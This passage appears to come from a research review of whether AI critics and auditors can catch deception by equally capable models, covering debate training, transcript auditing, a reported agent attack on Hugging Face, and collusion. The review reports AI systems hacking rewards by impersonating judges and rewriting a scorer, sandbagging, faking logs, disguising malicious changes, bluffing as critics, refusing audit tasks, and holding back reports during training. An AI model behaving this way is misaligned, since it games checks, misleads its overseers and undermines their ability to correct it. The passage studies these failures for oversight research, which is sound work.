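| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
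| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points, not significant | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points, not significant | 67%, 53% |

The last column covers only correct verdicts. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. The critic erred mostly by approving wrong answers, not by inventing objections.

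All the models were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of problems but checked answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time. Optimists rely on this generation–verification asymmetry, but it was present even in the two pairings where the critic made no difference. In those pairings, the critic was little or no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than the judge alone, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

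When the critic disagreed with the author, the judges also tended to summarise the disagreement as testimony instead of testing it against the problem. With only five pairings, and both conditions failing in the same two, the experiment can't show which condition matters more. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both before relying on a critic. Capability scores are a poor substitute, because the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same difference in problem-solving ability between author and judge, but only the Qwen judge benefited.

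Further argument after the critic's opening statement changed almost nothing. This is good news for developers who want to catch honest mistakes, because a single critique takes little compute. The result may not hold for deception, because these authors had nothing to hide, whereas a deceptive author would use its reply to explain away the critic's evidence.

### Critics that learn to win

A critic trained with rewards for winning makes different mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. Its reward came from a weaker Gemini model, which judged its solutions and stayed fixed during training. This method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), allows reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores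 without doing the task well.

Training in this experiment rewarded the author for any wrong answer the judge accepted, so over time it selected for flaws that the judge missed. Nobody planted the wrong answers or, in the main runs, told the author to deceive. But this selection makes the experiment a better guide to deliberate concealment than tests on ordinary mistakes, even if the author never planned anything.

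Without a critic, the author's reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell. The author learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then added a critic with the same weights as the author and trained both roles together. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the author, the author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed closely correlated with the truth for much longer than before, and the author's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with a correlation coefficient rather than separate detection and false-alarm rates.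 The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

The author's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The critic therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The researchers consider the lack of decline more important than the two extra points. A developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

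These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. It must therefore often have been winning against correct solutions. To prevent this, the researchers penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Even at 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated. The limit also has a drawback, because some genuine flaws take more than 150 words to explain.

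Telling the critic to be honest didn't work. After training, it behaved the same way whether the prompt asked it to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against the author. It pointed out real gaps in the author's reasoning, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question. When the judge couldn't reason before answering, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the author or falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem. Premise C4 assumes that the critic reports what it finds, but a critic rewarded for winning also has a reason to make up flaws.

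Letting the author reply made the weakened judge more accurate, although the replies were themselves full of capital letters and accusations. It did not help the ordinary judge. Replies may matter more when a weak judge faces a critic that bluffs, which would explain why the untrained debaters in Elasky and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from them.

The DeepMind researchers also told the author to give wrong answers on purpose. At first it obeyed clumsily, sometimes writing lines such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. The researchers acknowledge that this was a mild test. A deceptively aligned model would have a reason to resist training, which an instruction in a prompt does not provide. When the researchers told the critic to mislead the judge, at first it often missed blatant errors or accepted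 plainly faulty mathematics.

In another test, the researchers trained the critic using the true answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but its ability to convince the judge improved only slowly. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between discrimination and critique, but here part of the problem may lie with the judge, which the researchers suspect is stubborn or inconsistent.

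Debate training doesn't always reduce reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues describe similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which the author became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

AI auditors, which investigate a whole model instead of one answer, can also learn to make unsupported claims. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models, some of which had a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions. They first tried simple rewards, one for how concerning the findings were and another for success on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but they also had to include harmless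 models in training to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor matched Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, on the paper's combined measure.

### Auditing agents from their transcripts

A critic that can read a transcript of what the author did doesn't have to rely on the finished work. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested auditors on transcripts of models working on difficult tasks. The transcripts came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and people had reviewed them for misbehaviour. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news report on the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

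In one of the reward-hacking cases, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that would solve a programming problem. It noticed that its work shared a software library with the grading program and, without being told to, changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass. But it explained in its chain of thought that the official scorer would now accept anything, and every auditor that saw the transcript flagged it. The auditors included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, which are much newer than o3. They were therefore reading a weaker model's stated plans, which is far easier than finding a hidden flaw in an equal's finished work.

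The sandbagging cases typically came from telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing those instructions from its reasoning, which left the plan partly missing from the record. The detection rate may be lower because auditors depend on seeing a plan, though sandbagging may also be harder to spot for other reasons. The editing could also make the cases easier to detect if it leaves odd gaps in the reasoning.

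Hall and Thompson also tried two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to do the audit. The researchers think a different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's original so that their results would be comparable.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported a better result from a test on models it had made into saboteurs, which did not hide their behaviour. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of two harmless models. With so few models, this is weak evidence about error rates. A team that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still find all three about 5% of the time, and a team that accuses half of all harmless models would clear both of them 25% of the time. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, where attackers did try to hide the behaviour, auditors could not reliably tell sandbaggers from harmless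 models.

### How a good auditor can produce mostly false alarms

Even a false-alarm rate of 5% can produce more false alarms than real catches if honest runs far outnumber deceptive ones. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in the study by Hall and Thompson. With a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, that ratio would arise if about 3% of runs contained misbehaviour.

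Let p be the share of runs that are deceptive, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and an auditor catches 80% of deceptive runs with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Share of runs that are deceptive | Deceptive runs caught | Deceptive runs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
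|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 2.5% | 2,000 | 500 | 4,875 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The auditor is the same in every row. On a test set in which half the runs are deceptive, almost all its alarms are real. If one run in a thousand is deceptive, a reviewer has to check about 63 alarms to find one real case. At 15 minutes per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms would take about 160 full-time reviewers, and the auditor would still miss 20 deceptive runs. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%.

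Estimates of how often models misbehave depend heavily on how researchers test them. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) at Google DeepMind found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs, close to the figure in the middle row. Many of these cases came from overeagerness, and the rate of sabotage fell close to zero when the researchers made the simulations more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, no model started sabotage unprompted, but in 7% of cases Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage that earlier actions in the transcript had begun.

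Newer models may misbehave even less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report claiming that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, an unchanged auditor's alarms would become less trustworthy, because a smaller share of the runs it flags would be bad. Reviewers who see dozens of false alarms in a row may also stop reading carefully.

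A second auditor can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the bottom row of the table, an independent auditor of the same quality would confirm 64 of the 80 real cases and only about 250 of the 4,995 false alarms, so about a fifth of the remaining alarms would be real. But the two auditors together would miss 36 deceptive runs instead of 20. A copy of the first auditor that finds the same innocent things suspicious might confirm nearly all the false alarms.

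The work needed to dismiss a false alarm also depends on what the critic gives the judge. If the critic reports a bug along with an input that should trigger it, a computer can run the input and discard the report if the bug doesn't appear. An allegation that a model didn't try its hardest can't be tested this way, so someone has to read the transcript.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where a developer must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If an auditor flags a share q of all runs, the developer can estimate the true share as

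p = (q − f) / (d − f).

In the middle row, the auditor flags 6.875% of runs, and the formula gives 2.5%. The formula works well when misbehaviour is reasonably common, but even a tiny error in the false-alarm rate can greatly distort an estimate of rare deception. Suppose the developer believes the false-alarm rate is 5%, but it is really 5.1%. The estimate in the middle row rises only to 2.6%, but the estimate in the bottom row rises from 0.1% to 0.23%, more than double the true figure.

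### An investigation that relied on AI analysts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing whether the agents could exploit software weaknesses, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They looked for ways to cheat the program that scored them, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Investigators later used AI to work out what the agents had done.

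Two METR employees and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. Semafor compares the amount of text to 10,000 novels. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of computing credits. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran an internal OpenAI research model. Greenblatt describes the agents doing the reading as similarly capable to the agents they were investigating.

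In this case, equally capable critics examined misbehaviour that nobody had planted. They also had the authors' raw reasoning, which should have removed much of the authors' advantage. But Greenblatt found that the critics' reports often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. One critic missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another described differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The critics also produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which the investigators had trouble checking.

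Some of the errors favoured the agents under investigation. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as routine diagnostics. The AI analyst that reported this didn't make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the message board. That approval came from the other agents taking part in the attack. More generally, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

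The investigators saw no case of an analyst lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself cooperated in the attack, and the investigators worried that reading about the attack might make an analyst more inclined to collude.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. The agents had learned to fake the output of some of their own commands, and METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked output. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. But a critic that relies on logs has to consider that an author might have altered them more skilfully.

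METR thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes, but no group of people could have read so much in the time available. The main difficulty seems to have been scale, since a single analyst could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts and the investigators didn't learn about the faked output until their third visit. The investigation provides no detection rate because nobody has a complete list of what the agents did.

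### Which examples count as deception

METR's investigators also had to decide which behaviour was deceptive. In one transcript, an agent considered loading some code in a way that would look less suspicious. The investigators listed this among their strongest examples of agents trying to deceive or evade outsiders. An AI analyst disagreed, arguing that the agent was only trying to get past a program that rejected malicious-looking web addresses. If deception is an attempt to cause a false belief, whether this counts depends on whether the agent was trying to mislead a person or just get past a filter.

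Smith and colleagues argue that it is often unclear whether a model is deceiving anyone, even when what it says is false. This problem affects every example that a study of deception detectors uses. They compare some models to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may understand that whining will make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit.

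For example, researchers in another study rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or only acquired a habit of phrasing. The same uncertainty applies to the mathematics author that impersonated its judge, which may have learned that such comments earn rewards without forming any view of what the judge would believe.

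Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive, because a model that treats a scene as fiction may not be trying to make anyone believe anything. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but its reply began "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

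A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. The researchers think it more likely that the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself than that Gemini was lying, which would make the statement false but honest. A researcher could still label it a lie because Gemini says something different in other conversations.

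Doubtful labels make detection rates hard to interpret. A test might contain 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, of which 40 show real deception and 60 show only role-play or habit. A critic that flags 80 of the 100 has a reported detection rate of 80%. It may have flagged all 60 mislabelled transcripts and only 20 of the deceptive ones, or all 40 deceptive ones and 40 of the mislabelled ones, so its detection rate for real deception could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

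False-alarm rates have a similar problem. If human reviewers have labelled a deceptive transcript as honest, a critic's correct flag counts as a false alarm and a miss counts as a correct verdict. Reviewers are more likely to make this mistake when the deception is good.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, whether or not it means to deceive, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could train models to deceive, but would then have to show that those models had learned more than a habit. Or they could label transcripts using the plans that models write in their chains of thought. This gives clear labels today, but it labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write out its plan, so it can't test whether a critic catches those cases.

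Studying misbehaviour in ordinary use avoids the artificiality of role-play. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes running AI judges over 8,600 real coding transcripts to look for problems such as agents overselling their success. But an agent that says its code works when it doesn't may be overconfident rather than deceptive. And if an AI judge supplies the labels, researchers can't use them to measure how much that judge misses.

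The labelling problem affects the experiments in different ways.

| Experiment | What the researchers know | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, misleading summaries | A person planted a particular flaw | Whether a model would choose similar flaws |
| McAleese and colleagues | A person planted a particular bug | Whether a model would choose similar bugs |
| Elasky and colleagues | The answer is wrong | How the critic would do if the author knew the answer was wrong |
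| Kenton and colleagues | The answer is wrong, and training rewarded the author when the judge accepted it | Whether the author knew the answer was wrong |
| Hall and Thompson, reward hacking | Human reviewers considered the run a cheat | How many cheats the reviewers missed |
| Hall and Thompson, sandbagging | In typical cases, someone told the model to do badly | Whether a model protecting its own plan would leave the same signs |
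| METR | The agents attacked Hugging Face | How much deception the analysts missed |

The author's intentions matter less for code review than for a general deception detector, because a back door is dangerous whether a model planned it, followed an instruction or acted out of habit. Researchers who plant a back door know exactly where it is, but not whether a model would have chosen a better hiding place. They could find out by training an author model against a copy of the critic and rewarding it when a flaw gets through. Kenton and colleagues came closest to this by training an author model against a critic with the same weights. But they rewarded the author model for getting mathematical answers accepted, so the most it could gain by deception was credit for a wrong answer.

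## How capability gaps, shared blind spots and motives change the answer

Kenton and colleagues gave their author and critic the same weights, so their experiment can't show how much their equal capability mattered. Measuring that requires testing critics of many strengths against authors of many strengths. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran such a comparison with 14 language models available in early 2025. In each of four games, one model plays a deceiver and another plays a guard that tries to stop the deception. Nearly every model plays both roles against all the others.

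### Separate ratings for hiding and catching

A model may be better at hiding things than at catching them. In each game, therefore, every model gets one Elo rating as a deceiver, E_H, and another as a guard, E_G. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A guard with the same rating as the deceiver wins half the time. One rated 100 points higher wins 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

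Engels and colleagues compare these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expect a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, rise in a straight line, and then level off once extra ability can't help. A counting game fits this pattern. Two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The ratings level off once models find the perfect strategy, which is to stop at 1, 6, 11 and 16.

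Equally capable models have the same general rating in this framework, but one may still be better at hiding deception than the other is at catching it. Ratings for the two roles can start at different levels and rise at different rates as general ability increases. Suppose a guard starts 100 points ahead of an equally capable deceiver, and each further point of general ability adds one point to a deceiver's rating but only half a point to a guard's. The guard wins 64% of contests between equals at the starting level, 50% when both models are 200 points more capable, and 36% when both are 400 points more capable. Whether an equally capable critic usually wins may therefore change from one generation of models to the next.

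| Game | What the deceiver tries to do | Who does better with more general ability | Guards' estimated success across a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Go undetected as the one secret killer among six players | Both sides, but guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | The judge, who counts as the guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a back door in a program | Both sides, but deceivers more | 10.0% |
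| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company within five simulated months | Guards | 9.4% |

The percentages are for guards facing a much stronger deceiver, and they are extrapolations, since the strongest model in the experiment was only 274 points above the weakest.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to a critic reviewing an author's work. In it, even the strongest deceivers didn't do significantly better than 50% against the weakest guards. Guards improve slightly with general ability, so a guard as capable as the deceiver should win at least about half the time.

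The guard's win rate can be higher than its detection rate because the deceiver also loses if its program fails the ordinary tests or its trigger doesn't work. If 40% of attempts failed in one of these ways and the guard caught half of the rest, it would win 70% of the time. The game also doesn't count false alarms.

General ability helped deceivers more than guards in this game because more capable deceivers wrote more back doors that worked. Once a back door worked, it was no more likely to escape the guard if a more capable model had written it. A model that already writes working back doors every time can't improve any further in this way, so the deceivers' advantage may be less of a problem for future critics than it looks. Engels and colleagues caution that the back doors in the game were often obvious to people and simpler than real attacks, which can span several files.

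The other games are less like code review. Mafia should increasingly favour guards as models improve, but it has five guards and only one deceiver. In Wargames, stronger deceivers did little better than weak ones, perhaps because models of every strength used similar strategies. In Debate, both debaters count as deceivers, so the game doesn't test a critic against an author. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, so Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing.

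### Chains of overseers

Results for equally capable models also matter to developers who trust only a much weaker model. They could use it to oversee a slightly stronger model, use that model to oversee the next, and so on up to the one they want. With enough steps, the two models in each contest are nearly equal in capability. The 400-point estimates account for such chains.

Suppose general ability raises both kinds of rating one for one. Let D be the total gap in general ability, and let a be the number of points by which a guard outscores an equally capable deceiver. With n steps of equal size, the chance that the guard wins at every step is

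(1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))⁻ⁿ.

If the gap D is 1,000 and a is 600, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of six steps succeeds 62% of the time. If equals are evenly matched, so that a is zero, a chain is less likely to succeed than a single step. With a gap of 400, one step succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 6% of the time. The formula treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues note that real errors may compound, because a model that passes review with a hidden flaw becomes the next reviewer.

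### Giving the critic more computing

A critic with the same weights as the author can still use far more computing power. How much this helps depends partly on how developers combine the critic's attempts. In Backdoor Code, the guard judges each program five times and the majority verdict counts. Suppose a critic's attempts are independent, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a certain flaw and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about sound work.

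| Rule for raising the alarm | Flawed work flagged | Sound work flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt finds a problem | 30% | 5% |
| At least three of five attempts find a problem | 16% | 0.1% |
| At least one of five attempts finds a problem | 83% | 23% |

A majority vote makes the critic worse at catching this flaw, because most attempts miss it. Acting on any alarm catches it far more often but also produces more false alarms.

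*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of using extra computing power to check research code, some of it subtly sabotaged. The first, debate, gave little or no improvement over a lone judge. The second ran many agents in parallel, each looking for one specific kind of sabotage. It ranked a sabotaged project as more suspicious than a sound one about 9 percentage points more often than the lone judge did. That difference could be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that dividing up the search helps.

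*The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that nine language models mostly missed a signal that a 20-line program could detect, and that their performance had no clear link to their capability. Once told what to compare, the models did almost perfectly. This is another hint that critics can often carry out the right check but don't think of it.

A better critic helps only if the judge can use its findings. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), one model tried to sell another a used car with a failing transmission. The seller was instructed to hide the fault, which would cost about $6,000 to repair. A small third model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer of any concealment. Buyers refused the deal more often with these warnings, but less capable buyers still often accepted a bad one.

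### Shared blind spots

Five attempts by one critic are rarely independent. If a critic detects 30% of flaws on average, it may have a 30% chance of finding each flaw, or it may always find the same three in ten and miss the rest. In the second case, it would still catch only 30% of flaws, however many attempts it made.

Using a different model as the critic might help, if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. They start from an existing measure called error consistency. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let c_exp be the share that chance would produce given how accurate each model is. Error consistency is

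k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For example, if two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they match on 94% instead, k is about 0.67. The second model is then wrong on 70% of the questions that the first gets wrong, instead of 10%. If it can correct only mistakes it wouldn't make itself, it corrects 30% of the first model's mistakes instead of 90%. Goel and colleagues use a version of k that also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

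A study of 130 models found that their mistakes overlap more as models become more capable, even between models from different developers. The researchers don't know why. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Nine judges marked answers to thousands of hard questions without an answer key, and all nine showed this bias even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was right 51% of the time in a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41%.

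These were unintentional errors by openly available models on exam-style questions, and no experiment varied how similar two models were. The results therefore don't show how often today's strongest models would miss the same planted flaw, but they do suggest that a critic from another company is less independent than it looks.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that shared errors could mislead developers even if no model is scheming. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research used to decide whether the next model is safe to deploy. Training rewards the agents for work that reviewers approve, so the errors that survive tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Agents with the same weights and training data may repeat those errors across many papers, which would then seem to confirm one another.

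Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming. They run three tests, each of which an honest model always passes and a scheming model has a 20% chance of passing. If the model passes all three and the tests fail independently, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If the tests share a blind spot, so that a scheming model that passes one passes them all, the chance falls only to about 2%. Bowkis and colleagues write that debate doesn't yet have a good way to combine evidence whose errors are linked.

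There could also be errors that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A copy of that agent might see nothing wrong with the name.

### A copy or an outsider

An unrelated critic lacks a copy's knowledge of the author but may notice flaws the copy overlooks. Goel and colleagues suggest that the advantage of checking over producing may be larger when the two models differ more, but they didn't test this.

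For honest mistakes, developers can try both a copy of the author and a different model as critics, then keep the one that catches more. Deliberate deception is harder to plan for because the author can adapt to the critic they choose. If the author predicts that the critic will be a copy, it can test its deception on itself, since both have the same weights. To test it against a different model, the author needs access to that model or a good way to predict its weaknesses.

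Using both critics helps less than it might seem if the author knows their weaknesses. Suppose 20 kinds of flaw would serve the author's purpose. The copy misses 6 kinds, the outsider misses 8, and the two sets of blind spots are unrelated. A flaw chosen at random has a 12% chance of getting past both. But there is a 98% chance that at least one kind gets past both, and an author that knows which kind can use it every time. Such a flaw is even easier to find if the critics tend to make the same mistakes. A second critic therefore adds most when the author doesn't know which critics it will face and can't practise against them.

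### Whether a capable critic reports what it finds

Premise C4 is that the critic searches as hard as it can and reports what it finds. Whether it does depends on its goals as well as its abilities, and an equally capable critic may share the author's goals. This risk is greatest when the critic is a copy of the author, because any training that gave the author a hidden goal also shaped the critic.

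Ordinary tests can miss this problem. Suppose a model catches 80% of the flaws that researchers plant, and developers use one copy of it to review another's work. If the model has no hidden goal, the critic will probably report what it finds, but the author won't plant back doors on purpose. If the model does have a hidden goal, the author may plant a back door that serves it, and the critic may recognise the back door and say nothing. The 80% figure could be accurate in every test and still be a poor guide to whether the critic would report a back door that its copy had planted.

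Two models with the same goal may compete or cooperate, depending on the goal. Two copies compete if each one's goal is the highest score for its own work, but they have a reason to cooperate if both have the goal of keeping a certain back door in place. Developers usually can't tell which kind of goal a model has.

The usual reply is that developers can reward critics for exposing deception. In debate, for example, a critic that keeps quiet about a flaw gives up a reward. Economists have begun to study such incentives for AI. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) analyse agents whose goals and abilities are unknown. They assume that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. Their examples include scoring agents with the help of their peers and linking rewards so that agents compete.

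A simple calculation shows when exposure pays. Suppose the critic receives R more for exposing a flaw than for staying silent, values the flaw's survival at V, and expects the flaw to survive with probability q if it stays silent. It does better to expose the flaw if

R > qV.

With R = 1 and V = 10, a critic that is the only check on the author will stay silent. If another critic would catch the flaw 95% of the time, q is 5% and silence is worth only 0.5, so the first critic does better by reporting the flaw. This argument for using several critics is weaker when they are all copies of the same model. If one copy decides to stay silent, the others will probably do the same, which makes q large again.

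Opposed rewards also work differently when one model plays both sides. In the DeepMind experiment, the author's and critic's rewards always added up to 1, so a model trying to maximise the total would gain nothing by exposing its own deception. Training still pushes each role towards winning, because it reinforces whatever earned a reward in that role. This depends on training changing the model's behaviour and doesn't require the model to pursue reward. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but leave that problem outside their study.

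### Holding back during training

Training can reinforce honest reports only if the critic sometimes makes them. Suppose a critic would report a certain kind of flaw once in a million attempts, and training includes 10,000 chances to do so. There is a 99% chance that it never reports one during training and so never receives the reward meant to teach it to do so. A model that understood this could prevent training from changing its behavior by never reporting such flaws.

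This is why Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires more than debate. It also requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input and what they call exploration guarantees, which are reasons to believe that the models tried the strongest moves available to them during training instead of holding back. Without such a guarantee, the two sides in a debate could fail to find a flaw either because both were honest or because neither was trying.

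Developers can make it harder for the critic to withhold flaws it finds by training it on flaws they planted, each paired with a correct report. Training on correct answers undid the sandbagging in AISI's auditing game, but withholding may be harder to remove, because the critic could learn to report the kinds of flaw in the examples and still not report a kind the developers don't know about.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

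A critic has to read other models' misbehaviour, which could affect its own behaviour even if it starts out honest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether seeing a cheat makes other agents cheat, in 17 experiments involving six frontier models and 20,111 agents. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the agents worked on programming exercises with a faulty automated test. They were told not to get around the test and could report the fault instead.

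When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat had a much larger effect on models that rarely cheated alone. Of those that saw one, 94% cheated too, while Newsroom America reports that 4% of agents that saw only legitimate work cheated.

Labelling a cheat "rejected" did not stop most agents from copying it in experiments that changed only the label. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with no examples in view, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

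If other agents can read the work a critic rejects for cheating, the developer can end up with more cheating even though the critic caught it. Removing that work from shared records might help. Starting each critic with an empty context might also help, because one case then couldn't influence its view of the next.

Vaid studied agents doing tasks, not critics deciding whether to report someone else. An agent that copies an accepted cheat may have concluded that the rules allow it, which is different from protecting a teammate. But a critic that reached the same conclusion would have no reason to report the cheat. In METR's investigation, an AI analyst similarly gave weight to an approval that came from other agents in the attack.

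The spread of cheating isn't inevitable. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, warnings from agents that followed the rules slowed the spread. Two models with similar coding ability could therefore differ greatly as critics, and a coding benchmark wouldn't show which is the better critic.

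### Whether equals are enough

In his early work on oversight, Christiano called for an overseer more capable than the agent it trains. Such an overseer can repeat the agent's reasoning and still have capacity left to examine it.

Debate starts with an author and a critic of equal ability. Its theorems for realistic models require the critic to have only about as much computing power as the author, provided the argument has a suitable form.

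The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Suppose the critic is a copy of the author with ten times the computing and a full record of the author's work. The two are equally capable if capability means weights, but the critic is more capable if it means computing. Developers can often provide such a critic, because checking one piece of work takes little computing compared with training a model. But the extra computing and the record don't give the copy different goals, and an outside critic with different goals may not know what the copy knows.

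Researchers also disagree about how reliable oversight has to be. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate between Yudkowsky and Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky began by suggesting that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. If the problem is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, a critic that usually catches deception by an equally capable AI may be of little use.

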